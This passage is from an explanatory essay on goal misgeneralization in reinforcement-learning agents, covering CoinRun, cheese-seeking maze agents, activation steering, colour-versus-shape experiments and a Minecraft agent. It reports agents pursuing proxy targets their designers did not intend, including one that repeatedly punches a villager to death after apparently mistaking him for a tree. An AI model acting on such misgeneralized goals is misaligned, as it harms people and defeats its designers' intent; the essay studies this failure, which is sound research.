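The evidence for a remaining pull toward the coin therefore comes from one group's agents, and the better-controlled test found no such pull in another group's agents. If the pull is real, the agent could have a second, weaker end that some situations bring out. It could equally have learned a tendency to jump at coins within easy reach.

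### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues' agents have two outputs. The actor, or policy, chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, an action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. At test time the critic has no influence on the moves. The two share an image-processing network but have separate final layers, so the actor's moves can fail to lead to the situations where the critic estimates the most reward.

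Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. In maps of which parts of an image most affected the estimate, the end wall was highlighted at least as much as the coin, although the coin may still have had some effect.

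These estimates are the critic's forecasts of reward, not the agent's desires. In every training level the agent received the reward beside the end wall, so a high estimate there was correct. The estimates were wrong in the test because the critic had learned to predict reward from the wall or some other feature of that location, and the coin was no longer there.

Earlier work had found signs that the coin mattered to the critic. jbkjr and Langosco examined the published network with tools its creators had built to show which objects raise the critic's estimate. The coin appeared to raise the estimate in ordinary levels, but generally not when it was placed elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who had helped develop the tools, cautioned in a comment that the two sets of levels came from slightly different versions of the game, and that the way jbkjr and Langosco selected features might have hidden the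 coin's effect.

### Running through the wall

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the actor was heading for the place to which the critic assigned the highest value. They changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the character stood where the coin would normally have been, just left of the wall. An actor heading for the highest value would have stopped there or come back. The character reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

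They concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall while the actor had learned to "move right". Moving right was therefore a proxy for reaching the wall, which was itself a proxy for getting the coin.

The result is strong evidence against two possible ends, staying at the wall and staying where the coin used to lie. It is weaker evidence against an end of reaching the wall once, because the agent did that in all 114 cases, and a goal it has already achieved doesn't determine what it should do next. The agent also never had a chance to learn to stop, because in training the episode ended as soon as the character touched the coin beside the wall. The scene beyond the wall was new to it too, and the network may simply have produced the move that had worked almost everywhere else.

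### What the four readings make of the agent

The agent clears obstacles in levels it has never seen, which it could not do by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

The agent also does more than press right. In one of the levels that Armstrong and colleagues describe, it stayed near the start and did not approach the monsters ahead, although it could have reached the coin before reaching them. If the agent has only a habit, the habit is closer to "go right when it is safe and jump when something is in the way". Such a rule can be complicated without referring to an outcome.

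The idea that the agent approaches a cue fits its behavior less well. The agent mostly ignores the coin, which is the most obvious cue. If it were approaching the wall instead, it should have turned back after passing through it. However, the agent had little experience of approaching anything on its left, so the permeable-wall result does not completely rule out this explanation. The main evidence that context selects between several ends is that the coin may still attract the agent.

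The agent could still have a single end, which is to get as far right as possible. That would explain why it cleared new obstacles, ignored the coin and ran through a permeable wall, but so would a habit of moving right. The experts who first discussed the result described it in both ways. jbkjr and Langosco called "move right" an action-space proxy, meaning a simple pattern in the agent's moves. Hilton had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

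*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test that bears on this disagreement. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it would behave differently once that outcome was guaranteed. The paper applies the test to the existing CoinRun results. With a coin directly in front of it, the standard agent still runs to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end and takes the coin, so it did intend to get it.

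The paper applies the test only to the coin, but the same reasoning extends to the wall. When the agent reaches a permeable wall, it has already secured that outcome, yet it keeps going right. By this standard, it did not intend to reach the wall. But the test is hard to apply to getting as far right as possible, because with a permeable wall the agent can always go further.

### Tests that would separate a direction from a destination

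Three changes to the game would help. The character could start at the right-hand end, the whole level could be mirrored so that its usual end lies on the left, or the way to the right could require a long detour to the left. The remaining candidates predict the following:

| Test | Habit of moving right | End: as far right as possible | End: the usual end of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the right-hand end | Pushes against the wall | Stays at the wall | Has already arrived |
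| Mirrored level | Pushes right at the start | Stays at the start | Runs left to the end |
| Long detour to the left | Gets stuck | Finds the way round | Finds the way round |

Starting at the right-hand end is the least informative of the three tests, because the agent would stay near the wall under all the candidates. It would mainly confirm that the agent does not look for a coin on the left. The mirrored level would show whether the agent recognises the end of a level as a place or only follows a direction. The detour is the most important test, because it is the only one where the habit and the end of getting as far right as possible produce clearly different behaviour.

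None of the three groups that trained CoinRun agents to study this question reports any of these tests. The closest is an episode that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which their agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was in view and the agent only had to go a short way back to the left to reach it. This is good evidence that the coin was not the agent's end, but an agent that wanted to be as far right as possible would also have stayed at the wall.

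An agent might fail the detour because it lacks the skill to go left, even if it has an end that calls for it. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that the skill is easy to acquire. Their proprietary method used the original rewards and unrewarded play in 50 test levels to produce two guesses at the true reward: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person chose the coin. After 100,000 more steps of training on that guess, or 0.05% of the original training, the agent went back for the coin in the situation where the standard agent had kept jumping. It took the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

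That extra training changed the policy, so it cannot show what the original agent would do on a detour. A simpler control is to make the detour easy, such as a flat stretch to the left with no monsters or gaps. Walking it takes almost no skill, so an agent that still pushes against the obstacle on its right probably has a habit of moving right.

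## The maze agent that heads for the corner or the cheese

Unlike CoinRun levels, mazes require detours, so an agent that only moves up and right will get stuck. Langosco and colleagues used mazes in an experiment suggested by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In training, their agent searched newly generated mazes for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

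Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese lay at random within a square region in the upper right, which made the corner a less reliable guide. The region ranged from 1 to 16 squares across. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often in mazes where it was placed fully at random. However, the researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

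It is less clear what goal these agents had. When the region is five squares across, at least nine of its 25 squares are open in all but the smallest mazes, so the cheese is on the corner square at most one time in nine. An agent that walked to the corner and stopped would miss the cheese in many training mazes. To do well, the agent has to reach the region and then go to the cheese, but training doesn't determine what it should do when the cheese is outside the region.

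### Decision squares

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with this five-by-five region. The network has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or keeps it in place. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares.

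In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so we can't tell from the mouse's path which one it is heading for. In others the two routes start out the same and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the policy once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the region where it had been placed in training.

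The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so the agent with this network does not ignore the cheese. In some of the other runs, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

The original description seems to fit the networks with the narrowest training. Mini and colleagues briefly examined the others in the series and found that those trained with a region one or two squares across did not pursue cheese outside the upper right five-by-five squares. Widening the region to three squares changed this. Two networks with the same design and reward can therefore need different descriptions, and a result for one may not apply to the other.

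### Three distances that predict the choice

Mini and colleagues then asked whether features of the maze could predict if the agent would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which weights each feature and turns the total into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the runs and checked it on the rest. Of eleven candidate features, three kept a stable direction of influence in the combined regressions. In each case, a greater distance made the agent less likely to reach the cheese:

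| Feature | Accuracy using this feature alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Path length from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together the three features predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the features eliminates nearly two fifths of the errors. Since the choice depends on the layout, Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several context-dependent goals rather than choosing at random.

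"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" also emphasises that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese predicts the mouse's choice, even after controlling for path length. This distance should not matter to an efficient planner, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. The paper takes this as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

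The evidence for this effect is weak. The two distances are highly correlated (0.89), so their influences are hard to separate. Peli Grietzer reports in a companion post, *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent*, that leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The effect also varied among the 13 networks trained with regions from 3 to 15 squares wide. The straight-line distance made cheese less likely in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

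The evidence for the other two features is much stronger. Each feature's effect had the same direction in all 13 networks. Grietzer also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, which reliably made a move toward the cheese less likely. The edits matter because the statistics are biased. The agent picks its moves at random according to the policy's probabilities, so a longer path gives it more chances to go astray, even if it is just as strongly drawn to the cheese. Grietzer avoided this bias by measuring the probability of the first move at the decision square.

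In hand-edited mazes, moving the cheese closer to or further from the corner also changed which one the agent headed for, although he describes these tests as extensive but not rigorous. The corner therefore affects the agent even when it goes for the cheese.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked inside the network to find out how it represents the cheese, because behaviour alone cannot show this. Each layer of a convolutional network turns the image into a stack of grids of numbers. The grids are called channels, and the numbers are called activations. About halfway through this network, there are 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 activations. The researchers examined these channels on different mazes and found eleven with high activations at the place corresponding to the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

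A channel can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. To test whether the network uses the information about the cheese's position in the eleven channels, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze and replaced the activations in those channels with those from a second maze, leaving everything else unchanged. If the channels influence behaviour only through the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

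Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Cheese position therefore accounts for much of the channels' influence, but they must also carry other information, or the second figure would be close to zero.

A control experiment gave a less clear result. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the policy's move probabilities over every open square:

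| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But swapping those channels had more effect than swapping the random ones even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only cheese position. They suggest they may have picked channels that strongly affect behaviour in general. Averaging over all squares also hides large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

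The agent was also still selective after the swaps. It went to the place corresponding to the cheese in the second maze if that cheese was near the upper right corner, but if the cheese was far from the corner, the agent usually ignored it and went to the upper right. So whatever makes the agent's choice depend on the cheese's position still works when the researchers supply that position.

### Steering with a single activation

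Mini and colleagues next gave the mouse an artificial target by setting one activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to a large positive value. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, even past real cheese. It sometimes ignored the target, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and tried every open square as a target. The score for each square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. For a path of t moves,

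score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where p₁ is the probability of the right first move, and so on. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These scores do not measure how often the mouse reaches the target. If a square ten moves away has a score of 0.647, the probability that the mouse takes the direct path without a slip is 0.647^10, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 it is about 2.6%. The mouse can pause or take a wrong turn and still arrive, so it may reach the target much more often than this. However, an average of 0.647 is also compatible with there being many targets that the edit could not make the mouse reach.

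Targets were also harder to reach the further they lay from the path between the start and the upper right corner. This is partly due to the agent's ordinary preference for that path, since the edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from it. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

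### Two vectors that work in only one direction

In another set of experiments, Mini and colleagues changed all the activations at this layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and then without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They call the resulting 32,768 differences the cheese vector. They could then add this vector to the network's activations, or subtract it, at every step the mouse took.

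Subtracting the cheese vector made moves toward the cheese much less likely at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect.

Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, as it should have if the vector represented how strongly the network is drawn to cheese. The result makes better sense if the vector mostly represents the presence of cheese at a certain place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, and adding it would supply information the network already has. Other results fit this explanation. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

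To make the top-right vector, the researchers edited a maze so that its open squares reached further into the upper right corner, and took the difference in activations between the edited maze and the original. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both effects appeared.

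The cheese is better understood as a target than the corner is. The researchers found channels that mark the position of the cheese and could redirect the agent by changing them, but they found no such channels for the corner. Their evidence that the corner is a second goal comes from where the agent walks and from a vector that works in one direction. In some mazes the unmodified agent stopped short of the corner, so "the upper right part of the maze" may describe its usual destination better.

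### Where the two routes meet in the network

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project from the ARENA training programme, traced the choice through to the end of the same network. The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall. The mouse had to go up to get the cheese in one and right in the other. The researcher then looked for activations that differed strongly between the two mazes.

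Several channels in the last convolutional layer corresponded to directions of movement. Channel 73, for example, was highly active when the mouse should go right. The researcher collected mazes where the mouse stood on a decision square and this channel was highly active. When the cheese was in the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of these mazes, always toward the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse again went right in 98%, but toward the cheese in only 33% of all the mazes and toward the corner in 65%. Channel 121, which corresponds to going up, behaved almost identically.

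The network therefore seems to use the same late channels to move toward either target. The researcher hypothesizes that many components each push toward a particular move, some along the route to the cheese and others along the route to the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. If so, this sum determines the agent's "choice" between cheese and corner.

To test whether channel 121 influences the mouse, the researcher set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Going up is rarely useful in such mazes. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them instead of 40%. This confirms that the channel makes the mouse go up, but not that the mouse goes up in order to reach the top right corner, because removing a mere habit of going up would also have helped in these mazes.

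Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that another maze-trained network kept moving toward the top right corner even when the maze contained no explicit goal. Heading for the corner is therefore not just a misdirected response to the cheese. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and has a memory that lasts from one step to the next. They found that it stores future moves in channels, where a high activation at a location means that the network will push a box there in that channel's direction. This is direct evidence of a plan. In the maze network, which has no memory, researchers have found a target and a next move, but no stored route between them.

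### Corner-seeking as a stage of training

The ARENA researcher also suggested why the network has two targets, in an explanation described in the post as a wild guess. The network may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese only later, and training may have stopped before the first tendency had disappeared. Nobody has checked whether this happened in this network, but a simpler experiment shows such a sequence.

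In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues used a simplified version of the corner task by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse moved in an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. The cheese lay in the top left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the grid in the others. Training went through stages, with long plateaus separated by sudden improvements. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In a common later stage it still moved only up or left, but it took a route through the cheese if there was one. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese.

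In an open area, the first stage takes the mouse to the top left corner from every starting square, so it is a clear case of a fixed action tendency that resembles an end. That tendency would fail in the walled mazes that Mini and colleagues used.

Elliott and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between regret and complexity. For an idealised learner, they show that a simple policy with higher regret can be favoured over a complex one with lower regret until the learner has seen about n episodes, where

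n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Suppose the difference in complexity, on their scale, is 10. If the simple policy's regret is higher by 0.1, the switch comes after about 650 episodes, and if it is higher by only 0.01, after about 9,100. Corner-seeking should therefore last longer when the cheese is rarely away from the corner, because the agent then loses little reward. The relation between this idealised learner and ordinary training is still unproven, but the measured complexity of the trained networks did rise at each transition, as the theory predicts.

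### An end, a cue or a direction

A fixed action tendency is the least plausible explanation for the maze network's behaviour. The agent finds its way through mazes it has never seen, along routes that turn in every direction. Mini and colleagues also computed its preferred move from every open square, which is like running the rat's cross-maze probe from every starting point. From most squares, the moves lead toward the cheese or the upper right part of the maze. Changing one number in a channel that tracks cheese can also send the agent to an arbitrary place, which would not happen if the policy merely favoured some moves over others.

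Trained approach to a cue is harder to rule out. A mouse that had only learned to follow corridors toward cheese would also walk to a false cheese signal. The detours do not rule this out either, because the agent practised on 100,000 mazes from the same generator. Those mazes are very regular, with certain squares always open and others always walls, and the ARENA researcher wondered whether the direction channels would exist in a network trained on more varied ones. Mazes with loops, open rooms or irregular walls would be a better test. If the agent still found efficient routes there, that would be evidence that it has an end rather than a well-practised way of following corridors.

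The idea that the agent has a single end across contexts doesn't fit the evidence well. The same frozen policy goes to the cheese in one maze and past it in the next, and the layout predicts which it will do. Channels halfway through the network respond to cheese even in places where the agent goes on to ignore it. This complicates the explanation that the agent's only end is the cheese and that it goes to the upper right when it fails to notice any. The failure would have to occur later in the network, where it is hard to tell whether the network no longer represents the cheese or the agent no longer has it as an end.

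Grietzer favours a description based on shard theory, in which training produces many small decision-making parts, each active in situations like those where it led to reward. Cheese near the corner resembles training, so the cheese-seeking part strongly influences the agent there. One commenter on the post objected that the network may be too weak to be good evidence about more capable agents, and predicted that a single goal would describe agents better as they improved. The series of 15 networks offers a limited check on this. Networks with wider training regions found more cheese, but even the one trained on a region 15 squares wide was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner.

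### A fixed preference with a cost for distance

An agent that switches between targets may still have the same ends, just as a person who buys bread at whichever bakery is closer wants the same thing every day. The agent might assign one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discount both by the number of steps needed to reach them. It would then go to different places in different mazes even though its preferences stayed the same.

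Suppose that the cheese is worth V_cheese and the corner V_corner, and that each step multiplies the value of a target by a factor γ slightly below 1. From the decision square, the cheese is d_cheese steps away and the corner d_corner steps away. The agent should choose the cheese if

V_cheese × γ^d_cheese > V_corner × γ^d_corner

Only the difference between the two path lengths matters. Mini and colleagues found that a longer path to the cheese makes the cheese less attractive, and a longer path to the corner should make the cheese more attractive.

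One of their regressions supports the second prediction, although the path length from the decision square to the corner, on its own, predicted the outcome no better than always guessing "cheese". Grietzer added the length of the path from the cheese to the corner to the three main features. Accuracy rose to 84.1%, and a longer path made cheese more likely. The two routes part at the decision square, so this path is exactly as long as the two branches put together. Since the length of the cheese branch was already in the regression, a longer path could only mean a longer branch to the corner. The agent was thus more likely to take the cheese when the corner was further away, as we would expect if distance counts against a goal.

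Grietzer did not interpret this result because the feature had the opposite effect when he used it alone, and he saw no intuitive mechanism for it. The geometry does provide an intuitive mechanism, but the features are so strongly correlated that the result is only suggestive.

In the same regression, with both branch lengths held fixed, the agent was still less likely to take the cheese if it lay far from the corner in a straight line. That distance would not affect the choice of an agent that only counts steps. Straight-line distance was also the most useful of the three main features, since leaving it out reduced the regression's accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. A penalty for distance may therefore explain part of the switching, but a fixed value for each target with a penalty per step does not explain all of it.

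The reply also has to assume that the agent learned a much steeper discount than the one used in training. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a target 50 steps further away loses only about 5% of its value. If the agent had adopted the same discount, path lengths could change its choice only when the cheese and the corner were worth almost exactly the same to it.

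A more complex fixed preference might explain the agent's behaviour better. Grietzer describes an agent that gains value at every step from being close to the upper right corner, gains a constant amount for sharing a square with the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would prefer cheese near the corner because it could collect it without giving up much of the value of being close to the corner. He doubts that this model would predict the data well but thinks it deserves a fair test. If it did predict the data well, one fixed set of preferences would explain behaviour that now looks like several ends selected by context.

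The two accounts make different predictions for some changes to a maze:

| Change | Fixed values with a cost per step | Ends selected by resemblance to training |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the path to the cheese | Cheese less likely | Cheese less likely |
| Move the cheese away from the corner in a straight line, with both path lengths unchanged | No change | Cheese less likely |
| Lengthen only the branch to the corner | Cheese more likely | No change, or cheese less likely |
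| Start the mouse partway along the branch to the cheese | Pull toward the cheese grows with every step | Mouse may turn back |

Grietzer edited mazes by hand to test the first change, which does not distinguish between the accounts. He also tested something close to the second, and the results favoured selection by context, but he did not report how many mazes he edited or how large the effects were. Neither he nor Mini and colleagues report a controlled test of the third change.

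The last change tests whether the agent's preferences stay consistent during an episode. Each step along the branch to the cheese moves the mouse one step closer to the cheese and one step further from the corner, so an agent with fixed values and a constant discount that chose the cheese at the decision square would have even more reason to continue. Grietzer suspects that this agent's priorities do shift as it moves, and points out that data from decision squares alone cannot show this. The maps of the policy's preferred move at every square could show it, because they include the whole branch to the cheese. Mini and colleagues drew such maps for many mazes but did not count how often the preference reverses along that branch.

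## The yellow gem and the red line: what counts as the same target

In the cheese mazes, an agent could find the target by its appearance or its location. Langosco and colleagues ran a second maze experiment in which location could not help. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test mazes, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places, so the gem had the old target's colour and the red line had its shape.

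The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs. Langosco and colleagues left out runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They don't mention excluding runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line, where even an agent pursuing the line would have touched the gem first. jbkjr and Langosco described a similar result from an earlier version of the experiment, in which agents trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

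Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted. The training reward was consistent with both "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing", and the agent's behavior is a failure only if they meant the line. Whatever they meant, the agent seems to have kept pursuing yellow things, so we can still ask whether its goal persisted and whether "yellow things" correctly describes that goal.

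### Objects the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found that objects were missing from some of the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this completely erased the line objects about half the time and the gems about 20% of the time.

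This makes the 89% less impressive. Suppose an agent has no preference between the objects. If it can see only one, it goes there, and otherwise it is equally likely to reach either first. Since the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, this agent would reach the gem first in 65% of levels (50% plus half the 30-point difference in visibility). The right baseline is therefore 65% rather than 50%. The observed 89% is still well above that, so the agent probably did prefer the gem. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

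### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was five squares by five and had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. The first agent they trained on a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

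They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. In each test, every agent played the same 1,000 new levels.

The researchers measured skill by the average length of an episode. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moved at random took about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Because an agent can step on an object by accident, they also tested agents with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so reaching one object first 80% of the time indicates a full preference for it.

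Most of the 100 agents remained skilful and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered the same agents a green line instead of a red one, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

If these agents simply preferred colour to shape, it should not have mattered whether the line was red or green, since neither is yellow.

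### How a yellow pixel looks to the network

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The network receives these as three separate grids, called colour channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
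| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by looking only at the red channel or only at the green one. Both work perfectly, so training rewards them equally.

Suppose that an agent uses the green channel. A green line then looks exactly like the line it trained on. The yellow gem is just as bright but has an unfamiliar shape, so the agent goes to the line. An agent that uses the red channel cannot see the green line at all against a black background, so it goes to the gem. With a red line the choices are reversed:

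| Objects offered | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem, because the line is invisible | Line, because its shape is familiar |
| Red line and yellow gem | Line, because its shape is familiar | Gem, because the line is invisible |
| Red line and green line | Red line | Green line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mainly through colour. But shape, or something correlated with it such as the number of bright pixels, must also affect the agent's choice. In two of the six cases, both objects are equally bright in the channel the agent uses, so brightness cannot determine which one it chooses.

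The first 100 agents did not fit this pattern well. If those that chose the gem over the green line were using the red channel, they should also have chosen the red line over the gem, but hardly any agents did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds were responsible, because their colours are unevenly distributed over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

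These new agents allowed a more direct test. If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red one uses the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This is good evidence for the explanation, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. Many agents had no strong preference between the lines, which suggests that they used both channels.

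Agent-8894, named after its random seed, contradicts the simple version because it preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had used only the green channel, it could not have seen the red line and would have taken the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned the shape and also preferred green, though less strongly.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, because there had been only one channel to learn from. The agents instead split roughly evenly between the two objects, a result the paper leaves unexplained. A possible clue is that such agents chose a red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time, which is more than a full preference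 should produce. The agents may have been avoiding the other line, perhaps because they perceived it as a wall. Some may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, since it is also bright in the green channel.

### Outliers among 512 agents

The next experiment used a white line, which is equally bright in all three channels and so gives an agent more ways to detect it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on it, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects.

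Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. Choosing the gem of the right colour over the line of the wrong colour was the normal result in the original experiment but the rarest here. In 2021, the commenter adamShimi asked whether an agent could be made to generalize by shape instead, perhaps by training it with more objects. A different training colour, or in some tests just a different seed, can weaken or reverse the preference for colour. Brown and Young also found that shape usually outweighed colour in other maze agents.

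Two agents trained on a white line showed no preference for it over a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these agents were apparently ignoring that channel. Another agent, Agent-2875, did worse than random movement when each line was visible in only one channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines.

Agent-410 and Agent-1278 are the most instructive pair. Both very strongly preferred blue lines, so a researcher who tested them only with blue lines would have described them the same way. But when they had to choose between a red line and a green one, Agent-410 kept its skill and Agent-1278 lost it.

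We should expect some extreme cases when researchers search through thousands of results for unusual ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe one agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its scores were only 45–50%, and they dismiss the result as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the strong preferences, because the standard error of a score over 1,000 levels is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

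### Same end, different description

Suppose we test an agent without knowing that it uses the green channel. It takes a yellow gem over a red line, but takes a green line over the same gem. Both choices fit the description "something bright in the green channel, preferably a line", and under that description the agent's end is the same in both tests. If we didn't think of that description, we might conclude that the agent has two ends, yellow things and lines, and that the context determines which one it pursues.

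Whether an end persists therefore depends partly on how we describe its target. People see the objects as yellow things and lines, but a network that receives three grids of numbers may sort them quite differently. An end that we infer from one test can then fail to predict the agent's behaviour in the next, even though the agent has not changed. Bellot and colleagues derived theoretical limits on this kind of prediction for agents that use a world model to guide their behaviour.

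If we can describe the target however we like, we can always find a description that makes an agent's end look constant, such as "the gem in the first test and the line in the second". A description is informative only if it predicts the agent's choices in tests that we did not use to construct it. The colour-channel description does this to some extent, because agents' choices between two lines predict their choices between the gem and the red line. The evidence for it would be stronger if researchers also blanked out one channel in the images and found that only the agents thought to rely on that channel stopped reaching the target.

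The same problem appears in a much larger agent. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a 250-million-parameter network that plays Minecraft. It learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then through reinforcement learning. It usually begins an episode by chopping the nearest tree. The researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held him still with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes the agent punched him to death, apparently because it mistook him for a tree trunk.

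Jucys and colleagues compare this to male jewel beetles that mistake brown beer bottles for females. We could say that the agent still had the end of getting wood but was mistaken about where to find it. If so, it should give up once it has evidence that the villager yields no wood. We could also say that its target had always been "a brown upright thing under green leaves", which in ordinary play is nearly always a tree. It should then keep punching for as long as the villager looks the same. The killings fit the second description slightly better because they took about 20 punches each, but an agent with only about six seconds of memory may not be able to tell that its punches are achieving nothing.

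We can't tell from the small mazes whether the agents had ends or had only learned to approach bright pixels, because a five-by-five maze without dead ends rarely requires much of a detour. Some agents found objects they could not see, in an average of 38 steps instead of 96, so they must also have had some search routine.

### Stable preferences that training does not fix

The experiments give some support to the claim that each trained agent has a stable preference, but they also show that the training procedure does not determine what that preference is. It is easy to confuse whether a preference is stable with whether the procedure determines it.

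Many agents scored close to 80% over 1,000 new levels, which is evidence of stability because it means they chose the same kind of object almost whenever they could. Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. Such an agent might be indifferent, or it might follow a strict rule such as "take whichever object is closer", which would lead it to choose each object about equally often. The overall scores can't be used to tell indifference from a strict rule, but sorting the levels by distance could.

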